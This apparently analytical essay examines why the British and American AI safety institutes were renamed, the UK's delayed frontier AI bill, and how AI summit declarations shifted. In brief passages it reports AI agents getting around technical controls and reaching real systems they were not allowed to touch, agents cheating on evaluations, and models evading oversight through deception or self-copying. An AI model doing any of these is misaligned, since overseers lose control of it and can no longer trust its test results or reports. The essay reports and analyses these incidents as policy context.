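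On 30 November 2026 the institute published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). As quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, so the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They believed, though with much uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than anyone's capacity to control them, and they found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

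The institute also continued some research on everyday harms, such as chatbots deceiving users, that are not national security problems in the usual sense. In June 2026 its Human Influence team released RealityTest, a benchmark that measures whether AI systems admit to being AI when a user asks, in five languages and in both text and speech. The AI Security Institute's list of recent work includes RealityTest and partnerships with Germany and with Australia's institute, which has "Safety" in its name, so the new British name evidently did not prevent cooperation with bodies that kept the old word.

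There is also no sign that the government cut the institute's funding. The institute now reports a budget of £66 million a year, which cannot be compared directly with the £100 million of 2023 because that was the taskforce's starting money, not an annual budget. Its American counterpart had about one-eighth of its budget, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In autumn 2026 the government announced another £500 million to cover frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but did not say how much the institute would get.

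Kyle's promise that the work "won't change" was nearly true of the institute's research on catastrophic risk. It was less true of the remit, since the institute dropped bias and added a team on crime. In Christine Oliver's classification of responses to outside pressure, this is a compromise. Giving up bias was a small loss for the institute, which had done little testing in that field, but a larger one for people who had expected it to start testing more.

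### Why Kyle changed the name

Kyle, the minister, made the decision. He wrote "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute" in his statement to the UK Parliament, and he said in his letter that he had "instructed" the institute to test models wherever they came from, open or closed. The change was imposed on the institute, even if its chair supported it in public. If it was an accommodation, Kyle or the government made it, not the institute.

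Most commentators thought he was trying to please Washington. Axios, which reported the plan before the official announcement, connected it to the Trump administration's move away from safety as a goal. Meyer saw a strategy to align with Trump, and noted that Britain had joined the United States that week in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Transformer described the new name as primarily an attempt "to suck up to Trump". But none of the three quoted an official who gave this as the reason. They relied on timing, which is weak evidence because a new American government, a summit and a security conference all fell within a month.

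Vice President Vance attacked AI regulation in Paris three days before the announcement, but Kyle had probably already made his decision. By the time of the announcement, he had a new team to set up with the Home Office and an agreement with Anthropic ready to publish, and governments rarely arrange such things in three days. He could still have been responding to Trump's election in November 2024, which left three months to prepare.

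The phrase "freedom of speech" is better evidence than the date. The institute's founders had asked it to work on misinformation and manipulation, not to rule on what people may say, but American conservatives often describe work on misinformation as censorship. A British minister who only wanted to describe his institute more precisely would have had little reason to say it had no role in free speech. The denial makes more sense as a response to an accusation of censorship, most likely from the people who had just taken office in Washington.

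The government most often gave economic growth as its reason. The title of the press release includes "unleash growth", and Kyle told Axios that AI was a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress". A month earlier the government had published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for more computing power, training and use of AI. But Labour's growth policy was older than the plan. Ritchie and colleagues describe a new Regulatory Innovation Office, set up in October 2024 to speed up approvals for new products, when the government was still content with an AI *Safety* Institute. The Action Plan's author, Matt Clifford, who had led preparations for the Bletchley summit under Sunak, wanted support for the institute's evaluations to continue. A desire for growth therefore explains the tone of the announcement and the deal with Anthropic, but not why the institute would no longer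 focus on bias.

Hogarth offered a simpler explanation, that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". The list of tests from April 2024 supports him, as does the founding policy paper, which put both safety and security in scope. His statement fairly describes how the staff spent their time, but it is wrong about the remit, because the government had assigned work on bias and the institute had sought proposals for it. If the change had only corrected the name, those subjects would have stayed in place.

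In his letter, Kyle also justified the change by pointing to "a clear upward trend" over eighteen months in the AI capabilities that matter most to national security. This is a good argument for more research on weapons and cyberattacks, but better models do not make bias less important. He added that the change met "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", but cited no survey or consultation.

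The remaining explanation is Transformer's argument that combining ethics and safety was already a political burden before Trump returned. A bipartisan bill to replace the US institute with a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" lends this some support, since it passed a congressional committee in 2024, under President Biden. If Kyle reasoned this way, he was accommodating opponents to save the part of the institute's work he thought most important. What survived fits this explanation well, but it would fit equally well if he cared little about bias and wanted to avoid conflict with the Americans.

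The desire to accommodate the new American government therefore seems the most likely single cause of the name change, with growth policy a strong second and probably part of the same calculation. This conclusion deserves moderate confidence, because no memo or testimony about the name has come to light, and a minister who wanted American investment had a reason to drop "safety" whether or not anyone in Washington had asked.

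Events in 2026 suggest that the British government no longer avoids the word "safety" to please the White House. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that July, speaks freely of "AI safety" and has made it the main goal of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Trump, meanwhile, has said that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Burnham has not restored the institute's old name.

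### The bill that did not arrive

Kyle was promising to give the institute legal backing while he was changing its name. As Labour's technology spokesman in opposition, he had called Sunak an "inaction man" for relying on voluntary cooperation. Even Sunak's government conceded in February 2024 that all countries would eventually want some mandatory rules for the most capable systems. Labour's manifesto that summer promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, then said ministers would "establish the appropriate legislation" but did not commit them to a bill in that session.

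The bill's main aim was to turn voluntary testing into a legal duty, a much milder requirement than licensing. In November 2023 nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had agreed to submit frontier models to governments for safety tests before release. Jackson (2025) reports in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* that the bill was meant to require companies to keep such agreements, and that Kyle said in November 2024 he would legislate within a year.

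In a Times interview the weekend before the renaming, quoted by Transformer, Kyle still said that the voluntary agreements would become mandatory and that Trump would not oppose this. No law making them mandatory followed. If he meant what he said, the new name may have been a concession on wording, intended to make such a law easier to pass.

Later that month anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers would not publish the bill before the summer because they wanted to please the Trump administration. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science committee, had understood that the bill was "coming soon". Her committee asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether the bill had been delayed because of attacks on European regulation by Vance and Elon Musk. Kyle's department replied that it was still refining its proposals, which would "incentivise innovation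 and investment", and would hold a public consultation in due course.

There is therefore better evidence that American influence affected the bill than that it affected the name. People inside the governing party anonymously described the motive, and a senior Labour MP took it seriously enough to question a minister. The government probably also feared losing investment. Ritchie and colleagues suggest this as one reason it moved slowly even in 2024, before Trump's return, and quote Kyle on the need for "a bit of sense of humility" towards companies that spent more on innovation than the entire British state.

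By autumn 2026 the case for legislation had become much easier to make. In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament about a series of incidents that summer in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) got around technical controls and reached real-world systems they were not supposed to touch (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). In one case hundreds of agents had coordinated over several days. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute itself had all reported incidents. Narayan stressed that they happened in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced, and that existing good practice would almost certainly have prevented them. He announced £115 million for AI biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents with agents, but no law on frontier models.

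A month later he said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued, Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, called the copyright claim an overstatement: a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a prohibition. The argument also does not address the purpose of the promised bill. Testing models before release protects British users from those built in California or China, which British copyright law does little about. When Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London, it had to drop its claim about training because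 it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

The government preferred to extend an existing bill. In October the Cabinet Office promised in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) to consider loss of control and the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill sets security rules for essential services such as hospitals and power companies, and for data centres and IT providers. It would better prepare users of AI for a failure, but as it stands it would not require developers to let anyone test their models. But Narayan said ministers would "legislate wherever necessary", so the government has not formally abandoned the idea of a frontier law.

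The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety". It identified ten gaps, including the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reports, independent checks on companies' safety claims and any power to halt a release. The committee admired the institute's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to a new model before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

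Twelve days later Burnham called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", to keep humans in control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he wants developers to be open about risks and independent experts to check their work, and the institute will publish proposed international standards. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. For now he is asking companies to cooperate. Khan (2026) observed in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that "principles are not laws" and that weeks earlier the government had refused to commit to an AI bill or a regulator.

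An international agreement would be no quicker or surer than a national testing law, which would at least not need President Trump's approval. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Burnham's plan needs the support of both the American and Chinese governments, and Trump has dismissed the whole idea. There is still a respectable case for putting the agreement first. Most frontier developers are based in the United States and China, and a British law that annoyed them might lead them to delay releases in Britain or to cooperate only as much as the law requires.

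The government's failure to introduce its promised bill mattered more for the institute's powers than the change of name. The renaming removed one lightly studied subject from the institute's remit and left its access to models unchanged. The bill would have made it illegal for a company to refuse a test. The government never published a text, so the eventual duty might have been weak, and the institute studied more than 30 systems without one. Nor did the institute lose any power it had already held. But the government gave up its own election promise, or at least put it off for more than two years. Few people outside Westminster noticed, because the bill slipped from one session to the next without a public event like the minister's announcement of the new name.

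## The United States: one institute, three names

The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in June 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026. Its parent, the Commerce Department, presented the first change as a break with President Biden's policy. The second followed from an order that changed terminology across the executive branch, which makes it a useful comparison for the first. The institute's most serious losses came between April and August 2026, while it was still called CAISI.

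### From Biden's order to the spring of 2025

In March 2024, the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said she wanted it to reduce the risks that models pose and to work on hidden watermarks that let people tell synthetic content from real content, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. The institute was also talking to allied governments about a level playing field for companies that operate in several countries, so commercial interests were part of its work from the start.

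The institute tested models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it also led a government taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the members as experts from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. So national security was already an important part of the institute's work while its name still included "safety".

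President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. Within the month, he set out his own policy in an order published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The revocation did not abolish the institute, but no law protected it because Congress had never written its duties into statute.

The institute played no part in the Paris summit that February. It then narrowly escaped large cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, the new administration's cost-cutting office, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. The administration was also proposing to shrink the budget of NIST, the institute's parent agency. But Axios wrote that both Republicans and Democrats considered the institute important. Anyone who wanted it to survive had good reason to look for a name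 the new government might like.

### The new task list

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change to CAISI on 3 June 2025. The announcement, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), lists six tasks. The table compares them with the institute's earlier work, as Nextgov and NIST describe it.

| CAISI's task, June 2025 | Under the original name | Difference |
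|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards | Guidance on reducing risks from models, and work on watermarks | The guidance continues with security as its aim, and watermarks are gone from the list |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable" ones such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Same method, with a narrower description of the risks |
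| Assess American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition | Not among the aims Kelly described | New emphasis |
| Look for security flaws, backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Not among the aims Kelly described | New emphasis |
| Coordinate tests with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and intelligence agencies | The TRAINS taskforce | Little |
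| Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and secure American dominance of international standards | Talks with allies about a level playing field | From cooperation towards rivalry |

Testing and coordination between agencies changed little. NIST reports that TRAINS was still expanding under CAISI in May 2026. The institute's international work changed most. It had previously discussed common conditions for companies with allies, but was now instructed to argue against those allies' laws.

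The six tasks don't include the word "safety". How much that matters depends on how CAISI interprets "demonstrable". A tester can demonstrate that a model helps an attacker write malicious code. It is much harder to demonstrate in advance that people might lose control of a future system, so a strict reader could use the word to exclude that danger. But the three examples in the list follow the words "such as", and the staff did not limit themselves to those examples. The center's research blog has an article on AI agents that cheat on evaluations. If the center can't detect such cheating, it can't trust its own results about weapons.

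Lutnick's explanation was more hostile than his list. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This makes little sense as a description of the institute, which had no regulatory power and whose standards were voluntary. Lutnick himself was keeping both the voluntary agreements and the national security tests. His complaint better fits the Biden administration's AI policy in general.

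Carvao (2025) took the new name as a sign of a real change in national priorities, away from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" and towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. Lutnick's statements and the tasks that deal with foreign competitors and foreign laws support this reading, but the other tasks support it much less. In May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the institute had gone on testing models, although it had been expected to turn from safety to acceleration.

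### Who wanted the word gone

The Commerce Department and NIST (2025) both wrote that Lutnick was acting "under the direction of President Trump". That shows who had the authority, but officials may have proposed the name and submitted it for approval.

Shortly before the announcement, two sources told Axios that the administration planned to call the institute the "Center for AI Safety and Leadership". One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work.

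If the Axios report is accurate, the administration decided to rename the institute before it decided to drop "safety". It dropped the word late, and nobody has explained why. The draft name may have come from a new government that wanted its own label on an inherited body, or from officials who hoped to protect the institute. Keeping "Safety" and adding "Leadership" looks like a compromise that a defender would offer and a cabinet secretary might reject. Axios did not report who wrote the draft, so its report doesn't show which explanation is right.

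The institute's supporters in Congress had already considered dropping the word "safety", in a 2024 bill for a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability". The sponsors may have thought a different word would win more votes for the same work, which would make the change an accommodation by allies. The bill did not become law, and Lutnick used neither "Advancement" nor "Reliability" in the name he chose.

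Testimony would be the best evidence of why the name was chosen in 2025, but there is very little. Former officials have spoken anonymously to reporters about the White House's control over the institute in 2026, but none has explained the earlier choice of name. Their silence is weak evidence, because people who still hoped to work with the administration would have had reason to keep quiet whichever explanation is true.

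By far the most likely explanation is still that the new administration imposed the change. It came within five months of the inauguration, along with the reversal of Biden's order, and Lutnick attacked his predecessors' policy when he announced it. Peter Kyle, whose government had promised binding rules, may have renamed the British institute to accommodate opponents of regulation. Lutnick spoke as an opponent of regulation himself, so he had no need to accommodate them.

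Accommodation by staff or allies may still explain why so much of the institute survived. It escaped the spring cuts and kept its tests, agreements and taskforce, even though the secretary, Lutnick, described its past work as censorship. Somebody may have persuaded him that testing models served national security and American industry, or he may already have believed it. The draft press release slightly favours persuasion, because it shows that people in the administration were prepared to keep both the institute's work and the word "safety".

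### A renaming with a known cause

The second renaming began in September 2026, when Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" got 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes. On 29 September, a week after the speech, he signed the order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). Stanciuc notes that it cites no consultation other than the poll.

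Under the order, federal agencies must write "super intelligence" or "SI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that they need not rewrite existing regulations or contracts, and that the law itself stays the same. SI has the same definition that a federal statute already gives AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That presumably includes spam filters. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a proper definition to Congress.

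Agencies changed their wording quickly. NIST's general web page on AI, *Super intelligence*, dates from 2017, nine years before the order, and staff last edited it on the afternoon of 30 September, the day after Trump signed. The National Science Foundation, which funds research and does not test frontier models for the government, has a similar page, *Super Intelligence*.

CAISI became CAISSI in the same round of renaming. Its current task list on the NIST website has the same six items as in June 2025. The only changes are that "SI" replaces "AI" throughout and "NIST staff" replaces NIST's Information Technology Laboratory in two places. The order required only a change to "Center for Super Intelligence Standards and Innovation". The new name also puts innovation before standards and adds "Advancing", perhaps only to make the abbreviation pronounceable.

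When the institute was renamed for the second time, in the autumn of 2026, agencies that have nothing to do with frontier testing made the same change for the same reason. The new name was therefore not a response to recent events in AI, although the dates alone could suggest that it was. In the preceding months, AI agents had escaped from tests and heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown. On the day of the order, those companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. This makes the autumn of 2026 a good control for the summer of 2025.

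Pressure from opponents of AI regulation does not explain the use of the term either. There is no sign that they asked for it, and until then mostly those who feared what it described, such as the Future of Life Institute, had used it.

The first renaming was quite different from this control. It affected one institute and not the whole government, it came with new tasks, and Lutnick justified it by citing the institute's supposed faults. Trump's taste for new names, which has also extended to a gulf, a lake and the Department of Defense, can explain the name CAISSI but not CAISI's instructions to fight foreign regulation.

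*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes officials as mostly complying with the change from "artificial intelligence" to "superintelligence", but inconsistently. A State Department page describes an economic security programme as the department's main effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. Half of the twelve research projects in an Energy Department announcement had "AI" in their names. The institute's own website still carries a "CAISI Assessment" of a Chinese model. Outside the executive branch, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, predicted that Congress would not adopt the new term. Trump has described people who keep using the old term as "the enemy", which gives officials little reason to argue about the change.

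The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adopted the term voluntarily, renaming its AI policy programme "Super Intelligence Policy" on 2 November. The renaming came five weeks after the order, which was probably not a coincidence. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond reserves the word for persistent, goal-directed agents that outdo human experts in several respects, and keeps "artificial intelligence" for chess engines and spam filters. He thus gave the term a narrower meaning than the president did, while the agencies only replaced one word with another.

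### Money, staff and directors

Congress still gives the institute $10 million a year, the same sum that Araujo and colleagues reported in 2024, so its regular funding did not change with either new name. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, it had about $15 million to spend in 2026 because it also had a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernizing technology. Gold's August 2026 CNN report, *‘It feels like early COVID’*, put the staff at roughly 30, more than twice the dozen of 2024. That growth is hard to reconcile with a plan to wind the institute down.

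CAISI is still very small for its job, with less than a third of the British institute's staff by Transformer's count. Transformer also found that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found, and none from CAISI. This is a rough measure, since CAISI may report its findings privately, but the difference is striking because both developers are American.

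Some members of Congress want to give the institute more money. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted the Great American AI Act, which would authorize $100 million. A more modest bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the institute's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. Neither title contains "safety". It is more plausible here than in 2025 that the institute's allies chose their words to accommodate opponents, because the sponsors choose their own titles and need a Republican president's signature. But by then "security" and "innovation" were also the usual words for the institute's work.

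In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the institute, then replaced him after four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the official explanation that Burns was still going through the hiring process and the department "decided to move in a different direction". Transformer reported that the White House had intervened, partly out of hostility towards Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

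This looks more like a quarrel with one company than an attack on testing. The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, and its spokesman said Fall would help America lead the world "in evaluating frontier AI models". But Burns's dismissal could have a lasting effect on the institute. The people best qualified to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, and they now have reason to think a former employer may count against them.

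Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant his appointment to be temporary (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). But in April its spokesman had introduced him as "the next Director" and, in the statement Mitchell quotes, did not call the appointment temporary. The department gave CyberScoop no details about why he left. Representative Ro Khanna later wrote that the White House had reportedly ousted both Burns and Fall. There is good evidence for this in Burns's case, but little in Fall's beyond his short tenure.

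Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director while continuing to run NIST. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks. There was still none in early November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

### The halt in publishing

CAISI's best-known publications under its new name were about Chinese models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and on 1 May 2026 it published another of DeepSeek V4 Pro. In both, CAISI publicly compared American and Chinese models and warned businesses about security flaws in the Chinese ones, as Lutnick had asked in his list.

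Four days after the second evaluation, CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The notice disappeared from CAISI's website within days. Gold's sources said the White House had asked for the deletion because the notice would conflict with an order Trump was planning to sign. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay away from meetings with other agencies.

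Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported a week later that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected within the month. In a letter to two White House officials, Budd (2026) pointed out that the order put the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of designing secret tests of models' cyber abilities. The order also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Budd accepted that the NSA's expertise was necessary, but asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued on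 competitive grounds that published tests helped American researchers and companies and steered businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

The halt was only partial. Z.ai, another Chinese company, released its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a week after the reported pause, and the institute's website carries an assessment of it. In July CAISI and the British institute jointly published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. So either the ban had exceptions or officials relaxed it for a while. Both assessments were of Chinese models, whose faults the administration had good reason to publicize. In November the Associated Press reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

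Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and, where appropriate, to publish the results. In his letter to Lutnick of 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the party, cited reports that the latest evaluations of Chinese models left this subject out. He asked the secretary to justify the halt, the deleted notice and the departures of both directors, and to say whether CAISI would test Chinese models for propaganda in future.

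If the reports are right, the institute gave up a subject that this administration, not Biden's, had assigned to it. Neither a general dislike of safety work nor pressure from AI companies explains that well. Gold found that much of the industry wanted CAISI to be the government's main contact for testing, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Companies may like having a testing partner and still dislike published test results, but none is on record as asking for the halt.

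The better explanation is a struggle inside the government over who should test models and how secretly. Some officials wanted the NSA to do it. Others said that only CAISI had the right staff, and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would get in the way. Anthropic's Mythos, announced that April, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. This made secrecy easier to defend, because a detailed report on what such a model can do may help attackers. That reason applies less to the deleted notice, which only named three companies.

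The halt was a retreat under the definition used for these cases, because the institute lost much of its ability to inform the public. It came a year after "safety" was removed from the institute's name and four months before the next name change, so a record of the names alone would not show it.

### Reporting to the White House

In the autumn of 2026 the White House asked the institute's leaders to report informally to one of its offices, two former government officials told the Associated Press. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

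Critics see a loss of independence and fear that officials close to the president could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, and that politics could influence decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy on powerful AI systems. The arrangement is also hard for Congress to examine because it is informal. A formal transfer would at least leave documents naming the official in charge.

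Other people think the institute could gain influence and perhaps money. They can point to its experience earlier in the year, when formal distance from the White House did not give it much say there. The Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable with export controls, and CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before. Yet Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the outcome, which a group of presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought out among themselves.

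Answering formally to NIST and the Commerce Department had not given CAISI much protection either. Before the new arrangement, the White House had already removed a director, deleted an announcement and stopped publications. The critics are right about the danger, but it probably began earlier than they say.

A testing body can be close to a head of government without being ruined by it. Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the British institute, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and Transformer treats this as a source of the institute's influence. The British institute also publishes a great deal, including warnings that are awkward for ministers, so outsiders can compare its findings with what the government does. CAISSI has a close tie too, but it lacks those publications. Although it may well have more influence on decisions than before, the public would have no way to check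 whether the White House had listened to its findings or changed them.

The institute may also be losing the people who make access worthwhile. In July Transformer still listed Paul Christiano, a researcher who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, as its "head of AI safety", although the institute had dropped "safety" from its name a year earlier. In August Gold described him as its former senior technical adviser. Christiano estimated a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

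## The summits, the international network and the institutes that kept their name

A single minister could rename the British institute, and a single cabinet secretary the American one, but no single official controls the AI summits. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025), a memo that Velasco, Martinet and colleagues wrote shortly before the third summit, reviews the first two and calls the series "improvised" and heavily dependent on the host country. A change of theme can therefore reflect only a change of host, so each change needs its own explanation.

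### What governments signed

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), they singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and "issues of control", and expected to hold further "AI Safety Summits". They also wrote at length about public services and poorer countries, and recommended a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation.

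Britain and South Korea already left "safety" out of the title of the next meeting, the AI Seoul Summit. In May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the EU named safety, innovation and inclusivity as its "inter-related goals" in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). Safety was no longer the only theme, even though the summit was co-chaired by Rishi Sunak, whose government had done as much as any to put safety on the agenda.

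The warnings still became more specific. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2024). They described severe risks from models that could help make chemical or biological weapons, and from models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe unless somebody reduces them, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. China, which had joined the Bletchley declaration, did not sign the statement.

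Sixteen companies made a similar promise, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each would set its own risk thresholds and publish them in a safety framework before the French summit. If a company could not keep risks below those thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". No authority could enforce the promise.

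The Paris statement of February 2025, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, contains neither "catastrophic" nor "severe". Its short paragraph on "Trust and Safety" praises the earlier summits, notes the companies' commitments and promises more work on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity". The practical projects, all outside that paragraph, are a platform for AI in the public interest, an observatory for AI's energy use and a network to study its effects on jobs. The statement proposes no thresholds, although governments had agreed in Seoul to produce proposals by a set date. That omission was a bigger retreat than dropping a word from the title.

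A year later, in the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026), governments recognized the importance of "security in AI systems" and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

| Summit | Gravest danger in the governments' texts | What governments promised on safety | What companies promised | American and British position |
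|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Catastrophic" harm from misuse or loss of control | Shared research and risk-based policies | Nine agreed to let governments test models before release | Both signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | "Severe" risks from weapons and from models that evade oversight | Proposals for risk thresholds before the next summit | Sixteen agreed to set thresholds and stop if they could not meet them | Both signed |
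| Paris, February 2025 | Risks to "information integrity" | To continue work on transparency | Nothing new in the statement | Both refused |
| Delhi, February 2026 | None, only "potential security aspects" | A voluntary collection of tools and tests | Nothing new in the declaration | Both signed |

### When France chose "action"

The Paris summit opened three weeks after Trump's inauguration, but its new theme had been chosen before he was elected. On 21 May 2024, when the American election was more than five months away and Joe Biden was still a candidate, the leaders in Seoul wrote that they looked forward to the "AI Action Summit to be held in France".

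French planning had started even earlier. In March 2024 President Macron put Anne Bouverot, an engineer and company director, in charge of the summit, and five working groups began preparing its themes that summer, according to AFNU (2025), the French United Nations association. By July the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, reported that France had "deprioritized" the dangers of frontier systems in favour of its own vision of AI governance.

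That vision was closely tied to French industry. On the day of the Seoul declaration, Macron received AI researchers and entrepreneurs at the Élysée Palace and called AI a strategic priority, backed by nearly €2.5 billion of public money, according to the French government's *France 2030* (2024). On the eve of the Paris summit, he announced €109 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* describes the summit as partly an attempt to reposition Europe as a leader in AI. Rob Reich, a political scientist quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, puts French ambition first among three causes of the shift in focus from risk to opportunity.

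Bouverot also objected to the old agenda because she thought much of the talk about existential harm gave policymakers nothing specific to do. She denied that France had changed the global conversation on its own. Her objection is a fair criticism of Bletchley but a weaker one of Seoul, where ministers had set themselves the specific task of defining thresholds.

Growth policy therefore explains the French theme better than accommodation of AI safety's opponents does. The president wanted a national AI industry, which gave him his own reason to favor growth. Although opposition to AI safety predated the theme, with Marc Andreessen's manifesto appearing seven months before the Seoul meeting, there is no sign that American investors influenced the French planners.

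France's early choice of theme also weakens the case for a single influence behind the Paris summit and the two renamed institutes.

### Vance's speech and the two refusals

Vice President Vance spoke on 11 February, the summit's second day. Pérez-Urbina recalls him saying that he had come to discuss opportunity, not safety. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reports that he attacked excessive regulation and emphasized keeping America's lead.

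The speech came too late to affect the statement. All EU governments had approved their endorsement by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025). American diplomats may have asked for changes before then, but the result did not suit their government. The title referred to "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and the text supported gender equality, UN processes and measures against market concentration.

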